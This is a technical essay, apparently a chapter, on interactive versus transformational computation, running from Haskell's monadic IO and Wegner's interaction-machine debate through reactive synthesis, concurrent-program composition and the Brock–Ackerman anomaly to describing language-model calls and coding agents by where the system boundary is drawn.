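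Most of the evidence suggests that the designers changed the scheme for convenience. In their history, they mention shorter and more informative types, but write that "the big advantage is conceptual", because programmers can think about computations without handling the details of success and failure. They also show how to define *IO* on top of the old request-and-response type. The Haskell module *DialogueIO* does the reverse, turning an old-style program into a monadic one by feeding it a lazily filled list of responses. According to a comment in the code, the conversion is there just to show that it is possible. Hudak and colleagues wonder whether the special notation that later made monadic programs easy to read could have done the same for the older schemes.

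Monadic input and output also added some power. *The Haskell 1.4 Report* describes it as "more general and in many respects simpler" than the old system, and mentions two new facilities, checking whether input is available and reading single characters. However, the 1992 report already had optional requests for reading a file one character at a time, so that facility didn't require monads. A stronger example is the mutable memory cell, which a program can read and overwrite. In the monadic system, one operation reads cells of every type and returns a value of the matching type. The designers point out that nobody can write that operation's type with a fixed *Response* type. The monadic system can therefore express something the old one couldn't, but the gain is in how precisely types describe results. Programs could already take the initiative using lists, and monads gave them no new way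 to do so.

A monadic program can still be described as a function from the state of the whole world to a result and a new state of the world. The Glasgow Haskell Compiler defines *IO* in this way. The compiled program passes a dummy token in place of the world to keep the actions in order, and it performs input and output as real side effects.

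## A controller that must act before it has seen its whole input

In *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, Goldin and Wegner (2002) describe an automatic car that has to drive someone home from work across town. The car's output is a series of signals to its controls. If it had to receive all its input before setting off, it would need a map of every pothole and even every grain of sand, since tiny differences can add up to a different course. It would also need to know how the wind would blow and how every nearby driver and pedestrian would move. Goldin and Wegner consider it a form of fatalism to assume that anyone could compute people's actions ahead of time.

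A car with a camera needs no such forecast, because it receives images as it drives and responds to them. Goldin and Wegner add that a prerecorded videotape usually couldn't replace the camera, because the car's inputs and outputs depend on each other. Suppose the car slows down near a junction, and a waiting cyclist pulls out because it has slowed. On a tape of an earlier drive in which the car kept its speed, the cyclist stays at the kerb, even if the controller responds to the tape by slowing down.

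An early Haskell program also started running before any of the responses to its requests existed, yet it was still a function from responses to requests. Goldin and Wegner draw a stronger conclusion from the car, arguing that interactive computation can solve problems that algorithms cannot.

### Wegner's claim and the replies to it

Their standard of comparison is the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing published in 1936. It follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape of unlimited length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can compute any function that a mechanical procedure can compute.

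Wegner (1997) had already claimed that "interaction-machine behavior is not reducible to Turing-machine behavior". By an interaction machine, he means a Turing machine that can also receive input and produce output while it runs. He argues informally that a Turing machine cannot handle events that happen during its computation, because its whole input is on the tape at the start. His formal argument is that no finite tape can hold an interaction machine's input stream, because an adversary outside the machine's control can always extend the stream.

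Wegner's simplest example is a machine that outputs each input unchanged. He claims that even this machine has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, because it can reproduce any stream its environment sends. A person who knows no chess can play two masters at once in the same way, by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. Wegner says this person can win half the games.

As a stream function, however, the copying machine is just the identity, *f*(*s*) = *s*, so any skill in its output was already in its input. If we draw the system boundary around the copier and one of the masters, the system plays chess like a master, but the copier alone only relays moves. Wegner himself says that such a machine depends entirely on external resources, and that interactive systems can combine into a closed system whose behaviour is algorithmic. So if interaction gave a machine more computing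 power, we could remove that power by including the machine's environment in the system. It makes more sense to say that the environment contributed to the result.

The same reply applies to one of Wegner's historical arguments. Turing showed in 1939 that a Turing machine becomes more powerful if it can consult an "oracle", which supplies answers that no Turing machine could compute. But a machine that only copies its input would also output such answers if its environment sent them. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) point out in *Are there new models of computation* that Turing said the oracle could not be a machine.

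Wegner (1996), in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, a draft of the 1997 article, also argues from the fact that no list, even an endless one, can contain every endless sequence written with a finite alphabet. Wegner infers that logic cannot completely describe an interaction machine, and that proving the correctness of interactive programs is "not merely hard but impossible". This is too strong, because the program that keeps a running total accepts every endless stream of numbers, and a short proof covers them all without testing each one, which would be impossible. The program's stored number starts at 0, the sum of no inputs, and if the number is correct before an input arrives, it is correct after the program adds that input.

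Several critics have defended the Church–Turing thesis against Wegner. In *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) compare his definition of computability with the classical one. Ammon (2009), who sides with Wegner, quotes them in *Beyond Turing Machines* as arguing that "interaction machines cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine can compute.

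Cockshott and Michaelson give a more concrete argument. They imagine a computer that receives its input from a teletype, a kind of typewriter connected to the machine. Someone teaches the computer by typing, and the teletype records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, its owners feed the tape to a second, identical computer that starts with the same program. The second computer passes through the same states and produces the same outputs. They note that engineers have often used this method for testing.

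They also consider the persistent Turing machine, Goldin's formal model of an interaction machine, which keeps the contents of its working tape from one exchange to the next. They build one from an ordinary Turing machine by replacing each jump to the halting state with a jump back to the starting state, where the machine reads more input. The result is still an ordinary Turing machine, although it never terminates.

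The examples of the replayed tape and Goldin and Wegner's videotape are compatible. The paper tape works because it comes from the run that the second computer repeats, so it exists only after the first computer has acted. Likewise, a recording of the car's own journey would make an identical controller send the same signals, but the recording can't exist before the journey. Cockshott and Michaelson's example shows that the outputs are a function of the input stream, while Goldin and Wegner's shows that this stream depends on the outputs and isn't available in advance. Both points hold for any causal function in a loop with its environment.

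In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson compares Wegner and Goldin's complaint to the complaint that a Turing machine can't toast bread. A Turing machine can control a toaster or handle communication if someone connects it to the right devices. Aaronson adds that theoretical computer scientists have long studied interaction, for example in cryptographic protocols and in methods that let separate computers reach agreement.

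Some critics grant that interaction matters for other reasons. The blog post *Computation Beyond Turing Machines* (2003) accepts that Wegner and Goldin "have a good point" about the need to include interaction in the study of computation. Cockshott and Michaelson see a practical difference in how much information a computer can store and output. They consider a computer that starts with a blank disk and a program on a chip of 2¹⁹ (about half a million) bits. Unless the computer receives outside input, its disk and output together can never contain more than one bit of information beyond what was on the chip, however long it runs.

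*When Turing Meets Milner*, in ERCIM News, describes a model between the two camps, the "reactive Turing machine", which researchers in the Netherlands developed by adding interaction to the classical model. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022) object that the debate has concentrated on whether interactive models are formally equivalent to classical ones. That focus leaves open which mechanisms make a computing machine interactive.

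The critics are right about computing power, because nothing in the example suggests that a Turing machine couldn't do each step the car's controller does, which is to combine its stored state with the latest image and output a signal. Goldin and Wegner define algorithmic computation as computation whose whole input is fixed at the start, so driving is not algorithmic by that definition. But the car in their example has to send each signal before any later image exists, and the definition of a Turing machine doesn't include that constraint.

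### One rule for every possible journey

Before a game, a chess player could in principle write down a complete strategy that gives a reply to every possible sequence of moves, without knowing what the opponent will do. Similarly, a causal function gives the car a control signal for every possible sequence of images up to the present, so it doesn't need the journey's actual images in advance.

A deterministic controller that is correct on every fixed stream of images is also correct in traffic that reacts to it. Suppose that a requirement specifies which pairs of input and output streams are acceptable, and that the controller's causal function *F* gives an acceptable pair *s*, *F*(*s*) for every input stream *s*. In traffic that reacts to the controller, each output can affect the next input, as with the trading program whose orders moved the market. But however the other drivers make their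 choices, the journey produces one stream of images *s*, and the controller's output is *F*(*s*), which is acceptable by assumption.

The converse also holds. If the controller fails on some fixed stream, it fails in an environment that sends this stream regardless of what the car does. A deterministic controller is therefore correct in every reactive environment exactly when it is correct on every input stream. Correctness on every stream also covers Wegner's uncontrollable adversaries.

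Without that word, the argument fails. Suppose that engineers test a controller on recordings of a million human drives and find no errors. If the controller brakes later than people do, its car will get closer to the one in front than any human driver did, and the controller will receive images that none of the recordings contain. The practical lesson of Goldin and Wegner's videotape is that a controller can pass the whole test and still crash, because the test covers only input streams that other drivers helped to produce.

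But a requirement that covers every input stream can be too strong for any controller to meet. If a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a moving car, no controller can prevent a collision. Engineers therefore make the requirement conditional on an assumption. For example, the car must avoid anyone who steps out beyond its stopping distance. That distance depends on the car's speed, which depends on the controller's earlier outputs, but the requirement is still about pairs of input and output streams, so the argument above still applies.

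Such assumptions need care when the controller can influence whether they hold. Suppose the requirement is that no collision occurs as long as other drivers obey the traffic rules. A controller could meet this requirement on every input stream by driving so badly that other drivers always have to break the rules. The engineers would then have to change the requirement.

### Controllers that use chance

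A controller that makes random choices can be reliable on every fixed input stream and still fail when the environment responds to its outputs. Suppose a controller draws a whole number from 1 to 100 at random and outputs it at the first step. It fails if the second input is the same number. On any fixed input stream, the probability of failure is at most 1 in 100. But if the environment sends the controller's first output back as the second input, the controller fails every time.

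Each possible draw gives a deterministic controller, and each of these hundred controllers fails on some input streams. Any fixed stream makes at most one of them fail. A reactive environment uses earlier outputs to identify the controller, then sends inputs that make it fail. Computer scientists call an environment that fixes its inputs in advance an oblivious adversary, and one that responds to earlier outputs an adaptive adversary. They specify which kind of adversary a guarantee applies to.

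If the controller kept its number hidden until the second input had arrived, even an adaptive adversary could only guess, and the probability of failure would again be 1 in 100. The risk depends on how much the outputs reveal about random choices the controller still relies on. The problem also disappears if the requirement must hold for every draw and not just with high probability. Each draw must then give a deterministic controller that is correct on every input stream, and such a controller is also correct in reactive environments.

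### Requirements that no controller can meet

So far we have assumed that the controller is given, and reactive environments have added nothing new for deterministic controllers. But an engineer usually starts with a requirement and must find a controller that meets it. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a general method that would take a requirement on input and output streams and either construct a circuit that meets it or show that none exists. Büchi and Landweber published a solution in 1969 for requirements written in a certain formal logic. They also showed that if any controller meets such a requirement, a finite-state one does. Their method constructs controllers that are correct on every infinite input stream, which is further evidence against Wegner's claim that proving correctness is impossible.

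Let *R*(*s*, *t*) mean that the output stream *t* is acceptable for the input stream *s*. If a system can read all of *s* before it answers, we need only ask whether every input has an acceptable output:

for every *s* there is a *t* such that *R*(*s*, *t*).

If the system has to answer as it goes along, the requirement must be realizable, meaning that a single causal function meets it for every possible input stream:

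there is a causal function *F* such that, for every *s*, *R*(*s*, *F*(*s*)).

If every input has an acceptable output, some function maps each input to such an output. But that function may have to look ahead, like the trading program that needed tomorrow's price. The reactive requirement therefore differs from the transformational one only in that the function must be causal.

No controller can meet the requirement "output now what will be input next", where all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, because the next input may be the opposite of whatever the controller outputs. For the input 0, 1, 1, 0, …, the output must begin 1, 1, 0. Every endless input stream has exactly one acceptable output, which the tail function gives, but that function is not causal, so no controller can compute it.

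An environment that always sends the opposite of the controller's last output defeats every controller for this task, including randomized ones. No fixed input stream does that, because for any particular stream, some controller ignores its input and happens to send the right answers. Checking a given deterministic controller therefore doesn't require a reactive environment, but a single reactive environment can show that no controller can do the task. To this extent, Wegner was right to emphasize adversaries.

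This limits what an analyst can do by lengthening the period that counts as one input. We can safely treat the car's whole journey as a single input when describing an existing controller, provided we remember that its function is causal. Doing so is a mistake when deciding what a controller must do, because every complete journey may have an acceptable series of signals even if no controller could produce those signals in time.

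Small changes can make an unrealizable requirement realizable. A controller can meet "output now what was input last" by storing one value. The requirement "output 1 at the first step exactly when a 1 will arrive at some point" is unrealizable, but "output 1 at some point exactly when a 1 arrives at some point" is easy to meet, because the controller can wait for the 1. A car's controller can't always wait, and it can't be built to brake exactly when a hidden child is about to run into the road. Engineers can instead make the car drive slowly past parked cars, or add a sensor that detects the child earlier.

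A requirement that every input has an acceptable output can also permit absurd behaviour when outputs return as inputs. Ruess (2024), in *Solving Causal Stream Inclusions*, considers a component with two input streams of 0s and 1s, whose output must contain as many 1s as both inputs together. Suppose its output is connected back to one input and the other input receives only 0s. The output then only has to contain as many 1s as itself, which is always true, so the component could output a 1 justified only by that same 1 returning as input. Ruess notes that we can prove the expected result, an output with no 1s, only by assuming that the component is causal. A causal component that meets the requirement on every input can't output a 1 before it has received one, since all the remaining inputs might be 0. If each output also takes a step to return, the component never outputs a 1, because it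 would have to receive one first.

### How hard it is to tell

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, studied Church's problem for linear temporal logic, a notation for describing streams with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". In this logic, the look-ahead requirement is written "always, the output is 1 exactly when the next input is 1".

A formula is satisfiable if at least one pair of input and output streams makes it true. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input. Deciding whether a formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete. Pnueli and Rosner's method takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length, and no method can avoid such growth in the worst case. When n is 6, 2ⁿ is 64, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 18 billion billion.

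Satisfiability is weaker than the transformational requirement, because it requires an acceptable output for at least one input rather than for every input. Deciding the transformational requirement is complete for exponential space, which lies between the complexity classes for satisfiability and realizability. Nobody has proved that exponential space is strictly smaller than 2EXPTIME, the class for realizability, so the proven gap in difficulty is between realizability and satisfiability. The look-ahead example still shows that realizability and the transformational requirement are different conditions.

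Much of the additional computation comes from uncertainty about the future. To check satisfiability, a program can guess a pair of streams step by step, along with which parts of the formula will come true later. The usual method represents these guesses as a machine that may have exponentially many states. A controller can't rely on guesses, because its past outputs must remain acceptable however the input continues. The synthesis method therefore converts the guessing machine into a deterministic one that tracks all possible guesses at once, which can cause a second exponential increase. It then treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses inputs and the controller chooses outputs. The requirement is realizable if the controller has a winning strategy.

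### The price of acting early

When a perfect response would require knowing the future, an engineer can ask how close a causal controller can come to it. This question has an exact answer in the ski-rental problem, a standard example in the study of algorithms that receive their input piece by piece. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10. Each morning the skier learns whether the season has lasted another day and, if it has, chooses to rent or buy. After buying, the skier pays nothing more.

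A skier who knew the length of the season in advance would rent every day if it lasted fewer than ten days and buy on the first day if it lasted more than ten. At exactly ten days, both choices cost 10. The lowest possible cost for a season of *D* days is therefore the smaller of *D* and 10.

Without knowing when the season will end, a skier following a deterministic rule either buys on a chosen day, if the season is still going, or never buys. A skier who never buys can pay any multiple of the lowest possible cost if the season is long enough. For a skier who buys on day *k*, the worst case is that the season ends that day, after the skier has paid *k* − 1 in rent and 10 for the skis, a total of *k* + 9.

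| Day of purchase | Cost if the season ends that day | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The best deterministic rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. In the worst case this costs 19, when the best choice in hindsight would have cost 10. The requirement "never pay more than 1.9 times the best cost" is therefore realizable by a deterministic rule, but it would not be if the limit were 1.8. Someone who knew the length of the season in advance could meet either limit.

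Choosing the purchase day at random helps if the length of the season doesn't depend on the skier. The best such rule draws a day from 1 to 10, with later days more likely. For any fixed length of season, its average cost is at most about 1.54 times the best cost. But suppose the skier always goes with a friend who loses interest as soon as the skier buys skis, which ends the season. The random rule then costs 15.35 on average, about 2.4 times the average best cost in hindsight, which is 6.35. Always buying on the tenth day still costs 19 when the best cost is 10, because that rule's guarantee already covered a season that ends on the day of purchase.

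## Components that compute the same thing alone but behave differently when connected

The environment of one part of a program may be the rest of the program, rather than something outside the computer such as traffic or a market. Suppose a program sorts a list by giving half of it to each of two processes, which then exchange items until every item is in the right place. The user supplies one list and gets one list back, so the program as a whole is transformational. But each process sends and receives items throughout the run, and the items it receives can depend on those it has sent.

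Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, argues that a concurrent program whose processes interact must be viewed as reactive, even if its only purpose is to compute one output from one input. If the processes don't interact, because each computes its own part of the output, essentially the same proof methods work as for a sequential program. Lamport says the difficulty of concurrent programs comes from the interaction, an insight he credits to Harel and Pnueli. Computer scientists originally thought it came from many things happening at once.

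Proving a sequential program correct typically means stating what is true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For interacting processes, the proof must also cover what stays true throughout the run, because another process may act at any point. The Owicki-Gries method therefore checks that no statement in one process can invalidate the assumptions used in another's proof. Lamport notes that the number of checks for a program of *n* statements grows with *n*² instead of *n*.

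Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, count all concurrent programs as reactive for a similar reason. They write that one has to study each component through its interaction with the others, whatever the complete system is for. The sorting program is therefore transformational at its outer boundary and reactive at the boundary of each process. Similarly, an AI agent can take in one task and return one result if we draw the boundary around both the agent and its workspace.

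### Adding 2 once or adding 1 twice

Two components can compute the same function and still affect their neighbours differently. The following program adds 2 to a variable *x*. The sign := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left.

```
x := x + 2
```

Another program adds 1 to *x*, twice:

```
x := x + 1
x := x + 1
```

If either program runs alone, the final value of *x* is its initial value plus 2. As transformational programs they are interchangeable.

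Now suppose that *x* starts at 0 and that another process copies *x* into a second variable with the single statement *y* := *x*. Each statement is one indivisible step, but the copy can happen at any time. If the process runs alongside the program that adds 2 at once, *y* ends up as 0 or 2. If it runs alongside the program that adds 1 twice, the copy can also happen between the two additions, so *y* can end up as 0, 1 or 2. Both programs compute the same function from the initial to the final value of *x*, so that function isn't enough to determine whether *y* can be 1.

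Manna and Pnueli (1981) state in *Verification of Concurrent Programs* that when two processes run in parallel, we cannot infer what the combined program computes from what each process computes alone, because the processes may interfere with each other. Any workable verification method therefore has to account for what happens during a run.

For the copying process, we need only list the values that *x* takes, which are 0, 2 for one program and 0, 1, 2 for the other. Repetitions in this list don't matter. A real processor may carry out *x* := *x* + 2 as three instructions, which load the old value, add 2 and store the result. The variable then stays at 0 for two instructions before changing to 2, but the copying process still finds only 0 or 2. Lamport calls such repetitions "stuttering" and compares them to a clock that shows seconds. If we ignore the seconds, its display might go 11:23,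 11:23, 11:23, 11:24. It should still count as a correct clock for hours and minutes, so a good specification permits the repetitions.

The list of values isn't enough if the neighbouring process can also change *x*. Consider a third program, which saves the initial value of *x* in a private variable *r*:

```
r := x
x := r + 1
x := r + 2
```

Run alone, it takes *x* from 0 to 1 to 2, exactly like the program that adds 1 twice. But suppose a neighbouring process doubles *x* once, at an unpredictable moment.

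| When the doubling happens | Final *x* if the program adds 1 twice | Final *x* if the program uses *r* |
|---|---|---|
| While *x* is still 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After *x* has become 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After *x* has become 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row, the doubling changes *x* from 1 to 2. The program that adds 1 twice then makes it 3, whereas the program with the private variable sets *x* to 2 regardless of the change. To predict both results, we need to know what each step would do with any value *x* might have, including values that never occur when the program runs alone.

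Computer scientists call a description of components compositional if it suffices to work out how the components behave when connected. Reich defines the term for properties in general, calling a property compositional if we can determine it for the whole from the same property of the parts and how they are put together. Mass is compositional, because the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of the parts. The resonance frequency of a circuit made of a resistor, a coil and a capacitor is not compositional, because none of the three has a resonance frequency.

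Whether a description is compositional depends on which connections we allow. If programs run one after another, the function from initial to final values is compositional. For example, adding 2 and then doubling gives 2(*x* + 2), whether the program adds the 2 at once or in two steps. The function from initial to final values is no longer compositional when programs run side by side and share a variable.

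### The Brock–Ackerman anomaly

Shared variables cause the problem in these examples. Kahn's deterministic networks avoid it by letting components communicate only through channels, so the components' stream functions determine the whole network's output. But Brock points out that some useful systems can't be deterministic in Kahn's sense. He imagines a computer with one printer and several users. If the arrival times of requests can't affect the printing order, the system might have to print Alice's file before Zane's in every case, and Zane would wait forever if Alice never sent a file.

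The printer needs a merge, a component that combines two input streams into one, roughly in order of arrival. If one input is 5, 6 and the other is 7, the output can be 5, 6, 7 or 5, 7, 6 or 7, 5, 6. The output is no longer a function of the two input histories, but we can still list the possible outputs for each pair. Such a list is called a history relation, and it is the most obvious way to extend Kahn's stream functions to nondeterministic components.

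Brock shows that history relations are not compositional by constructing two components that have the same history relation but give different results in the same network. He had published the example earlier with Ackerman, and it became known as the Brock–Ackerman anomaly, according to Stark's *Compositional Relational Semantics for Indeterminate Dataflow Networks*.

Each component has a left and a right input. Each input feeds a duplicator, which outputs two copies of the first value it receives and ignores everything after that. A merge combines the copies from the two duplicators into one stream, and a gate lets through only the first two values of that stream. The components differ only in when the gate releases the first value. In the "early" component, the gate releases it as soon as it arrives. In the "late" component, the gate holds it until the second value arrives, and then releases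 both.

If *a* is the first value on the left and *b* the first value on the right, both components have this history relation:

| Left input | Right input | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty |
| *a*, … | Empty | *a*, *a* |
| Empty | *b*, … | *b*, *b* |
| *a*, … | *b*, … | *a*, *a* or *a*, *b* or *b*, *a* or *b*, *b* |

Because of the duplicators, the late gate releases the same values as the early gate would, only later. Once any value enters the component, at least two values are on their way to the gate, so the late gate never holds a value forever.

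Brock then connects the output back to the right input through a component that multiplies each value by 5. The left input receives the single value 1. He suggests that readers act out the run with three pennies and two nickels.

| Step | Network with the early component | Network with the late component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The left duplicator turns 1 into 1, 1 | The left duplicator turns 1 into 1, 1 |
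| 2 | The merge passes on a 1, as it has nothing else | The merge passes on a 1, as it has nothing else |
| 3 | The gate releases the 1 | The gate holds the 1 |
| 4 | The 1 returns as 5, which the right duplicator turns into 5, 5 | Nothing has come out, so nothing returns |
| 5 | The merge passes on either the other 1 or a 5 | The merge passes on the other 1 |
| 6 | The gate releases that value | The gate releases 1, 1 |
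| Total output | 1, 1 or 1, 5 | 1, 1 |

With the early component, the merge may also pass on its other 1 before the 5 arrives, which again gives 1, 1. With the late component, a 5 comes back only after the gate has released its second and last value.

No rule could predict these results from history relations alone. Both networks connect the same multiplier in the same way to components with the same history relation. Any rule that used only this information would give the same answer for both, and that answer would be wrong for at least one.

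Looking for a fixed point, as Kahn did, doesn't help either, because there are several. If the output is 1, 1, the right input is 5, 5, and the history relation allows the output 1, 1 for those inputs. If the output is 1, 5, the right input is 5, 25, and the relation allows that output too. It also allows 0, 0, because 5 times 0 is 0, although nothing ever puts a 0 into the network. Kahn's method takes the fixed point that is a prefix of all the others, but none of these three is a prefix of another.

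The history relation doesn't record when a component releases each output relative to its inputs. It records that a component can output 1, 5 if 1 enters on the left and 5 on the right, but not whether the 5 must enter before the 1 comes out. The late component releases the 1 only after the 5 has entered. In this network there is no 5 until the 1 has come out, so the late component cannot output 1, 5 this way.

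An experimenter can distinguish the two components by waiting for the first output before choosing the right-hand input, but not by fixing both input streams in advance and comparing only the complete outputs. Suppose the experimenter enters 1 on the left, sees a 1 come out and then enters 7 on the right. The early component may output 7 next, but the late component's second output is already fixed as 1. This resembles the failure of the controller that drew a random number and then revealed the number, which was reliable on every fixed stream but failed when the environment responded to its output.

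Keller had earlier given a simpler example, in which a 5 passes through a merge and causes a 6 to arrive at the merge's other input. The output must be 5, 6, but a calculation that only looks up what a merge can do with the inputs 5 and 6 also allows 6, 5. Brock objects that this shows only that one method of calculation fails, and that a better method might still work with history relations, for instance by requiring that later output never rewrite earlier output. His own example rules out every method based on history relations. Stark adds that, apart from deterministic components, Brock's example needs only a weak kind of merge, so it applies to practically every interesting class of nondeterministic network.

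### Recording what has to come first

Brock repairs the history relation by adding a little information about order. He describes a component by the set of all its scenarios. A scenario consists of an input history, an output history and a record of which values must come before which others. Values in the same channel are ordered by arrival, and each output comes after all the inputs that contributed to it.

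The two components have different scenarios for the inputs 1 and 5 and the output 1, 5. In the early component, the first output depends only on the 1, and the second depends on both inputs. In the late component, both outputs depend on both inputs, because the gate releases nothing until the 5 reaches it.

To work out what a network does, one forms every combination of its components' scenarios and discards those in which the two ends of a connection carry different values or a value would have to come before itself. One then removes the internal channels but keeps any ordering between inputs and outputs that ran through them.

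With the late component, the output 1, 5 fails the test for circular order because the gate waits for the 5 before the 1 can appear, but the multiplier makes the 5 from that 1. The early component creates no such circle, so 1, 5 remains possible. The output 0, 0 fails with both components because its first 0 would have to produce itself. Brock argues that these rules give exactly the runs found by following every value through the network step by step.

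One could also record everything that crosses a component's boundary as a single sequence of events. The sequence "1 enters on the left, 1 comes out, 5 enters on the right, 5 comes out" is possible for the early component but not for the late one. Theories by Milner and by Hoare and colleagues describe processes in roughly this way, and also record which events a process can refuse. Brock grants that they would work for dataflow networks, but he prefers scenarios because a single sequence imposes an order on events that have none. A deterministic component with two output channels would then seem nondeterministic, because its outputs could be recorded in either order. Pratt's version of scenarios, which he calls traces, requires even less ordering. It doesn't require values in one channel to stay in order, so it can also describe networks in which messages overtake one another.

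Stark keeps the idea of a relation but uses a more general kind from category theory. An ordinary relation is a set of pairs of inputs and outputs. A relation in his sense is a structured collection of behaviours with two maps, one from each behaviour to its input and one to its output. Two different behaviours can therefore have the same input and output. The collection also includes unfinished behaviours and specifies which ones can continue into which others.

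When an output feeds back into an input, Stark's construction keeps only behaviours that can be built up from nothing, with the output and input matching at every step. The late component's output 1, 5 can't be built up this way, because neither the first 1 nor the 5 can appear until the other has. Stark proves that his descriptions are compositional for feedback as well as for connections in sequence and in parallel.

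Stark's approach has two limitations. He says his description is not fully abstract, meaning it treats some components as different even though no surrounding network could reveal a difference. Also, the automata he starts from can't represent a perfectly fair merge, which eventually passes on every value it receives, although Brock's scenarios can. The shared printer needs a fair merge because otherwise an endless series of requests from one user could keep another waiting forever.

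### What happens when we add times

Another possible fix is to use Broy's timed streams, which made the lift's behaviour a function of calls from two floors. They record when each value arrives, so even a merge can be a function. Suppose a merge passes on values in order of arrival after a fixed delay, and takes the left one first if two arrive together. If 5 and 6 arrive on the left at seconds 1 and 3, and 7 arrives on the right at second 2, the output is always 5, 7, 6. The other two outputs in the untimed description require different arrival times.

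The result of the feedback network also becomes predictable once we fix how long every part takes. With a merge that follows arrival order, the early component's second output is 5 if the returning 5 reaches the merge before the left duplicator's second copy of 1, and 1 otherwise. Timed histories distinguish the gates, because they show that the late gate releases nothing until the second value has arrived.

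This precision has drawbacks. Brock discusses a scheme by Park in which components output dummy values, called hiatons, to mark the passing of time. In this scheme, one component that copies its input has a different description from two in a row, even though both deliver the same values in the same order. Reich criticizes Broy's timed streams as unnecessarily complex and argues that Broy's simple-looking formula for connecting components conceals the difficulty of feedback. Before two components are connected, the values on the channels between them can be anything, but once they are connected, nearly all of those values depend on everything that has happened so far.

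How serious this is depends on the system. Lift passengers care when the lift stops, so its engineer needs the times anyway. If only the values and their order matter, including times is a nuisance, because anyone who installs a faster part has to revise the description. Scenarios avoid this problem because they record which events must come before others, but not how long anything takes. Even scenarios may include more detail than most people need. Brock says a system's end users are generally interested only in its history relation, and usually in only a few cases of it. He would accept any program that satisfies their requirements, even if it behaves slightly differently from another acceptable program when connected to something else.

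### Functions that no single partner can see

Reich argues that reactive systems implement step-by-step functions, which he calls system functions. His argument also depends on what we count as input. If a system's behaviour depends on a clock, he counts each tick as an input.

A partner who sees only part of a system's input may find its behaviour arbitrary, like the lift passenger who doesn't know which buttons people have pressed on other floors. One of Reich's examples is a seller who receives an order and confirms it if the customer seems trustworthy. Suppose the seller decides this by asking a bank. A customer who places the same order twice may get a confirmation one day and a refusal the next, because the bank's answer has changed. The seller's reply follows from a fixed rule only if the input includes the bank's messages as well as the customer's.

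Reich calls the part of a system that is visible in one interaction a role. He describes a role as a state machine that may have several possible next steps, together with a condition for success. Two roles that exchange messages form a protocol, and he points out that freedom from deadlock is a property of the protocol, not of the individual roles. For example, suppose a buyer pays only after the goods arrive and a seller ships only after payment. Each policy works with a more trusting partner, but if these two deal with each other, neither ever acts. We can predict this deadlock from step-by-step descriptions of the two roles, but not by checking that each role works in some other pairing.

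System functions contain the information that history relations leave out. After one value has arrived, the early gate's system function gives an output, but the late gate's does not. Reich proves that system functions are compositional for systems connected in sequence or in parallel, and for loops that run a fixed number of times. For a loop that runs until a condition is met, the function of the whole still follows from those of the parts, but no general algorithm can determine how many steps the loop will take.

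As with stream functions, the input has to include everything that affects the system. If a merge chose by tossing a coin, we would have to count the result of each toss as an input. Even if the seller is a function of all its inputs, a customer who can't see them all has to plan for both a confirmation and a refusal, so a description of the seller from the customer's side still has to be nondeterministic.

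Moving the boundary outwards can make some of the hidden messages internal. Reich proves that two deterministic systems that each also deal with a different outsider can form a larger system with a function of its own, provided they send one message at a time and every chain of messages between them ends. If the seller and the bank meet these conditions, we can treat them as one system, and the bank's answer is no longer an input. The combined system may still look nondeterministic to the customer, because its reply can depend on what other people have told the bank.

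## A language model as a single call, a conversation and an agent

Suppose a shop's monthly report crashes whenever a customer has placed no orders, because the program divides by the number of orders. A developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. Codex searches the developer's files, reads the relevant ones, edits them and runs tests to check the edit. This takes dozens of exchanges between the developer's computer and OpenAI's servers, where the language model runs. At the end, the developer reads "The bug has been fixed."

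We can draw at least five boundaries in this deployment, and its class changes from one to the next.

| What the boundary encloses | Input | Output | Do outputs affect later inputs? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One next-token computation | The text so far | A probability for each possible next token | No, because there is no later input | Transformational |
| One call to the model | A complete prompt | A text, which may name a command to run | Normally not | Transformational |
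| A conversation | The user's messages, one at a time | The replies | Yes, through the user | Reactive |
| An agent loop | The task, then the result of each command | Commands, then a report | Yes, through the files and tests | Reactive |
| The loop together with its workspace | The task and the files as they were at the start | The report and the changed files | No, if nothing else crosses the boundary | Transformational |

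### One token and one call

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The computation ends when it returns these probabilities, and the software around the model then picks a token.

Developers can even request a single token. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, a developer asks which of three options is Latin for "ant" and supplies the start of the answer, "The answer is (". The call returns the letter C and stops. Only older models accept an opening like this. A newer model uses 32 output tokens to give a one-letter answer to the same question, because it first generates reasoning that the response does not display by default.

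To produce a longer text, the software adds each new token to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's outputs become its inputs, as in the running total, but this loop lies inside the boundary of the call, so the developer sends one prompt and gets one text. Many applications display the text as the model generates it. This does not make the call reactive, because the prompt was complete before the first token appeared and nothing the reader types can change the rest.

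OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, a guide to connections that stay open between requests, describes an exception. With "mid-turn steering", a user can add instructions while a response is still running, and the model continues with them included. The input is then incomplete when the output begins, and the same instructions can have different effects depending on when they arrive.

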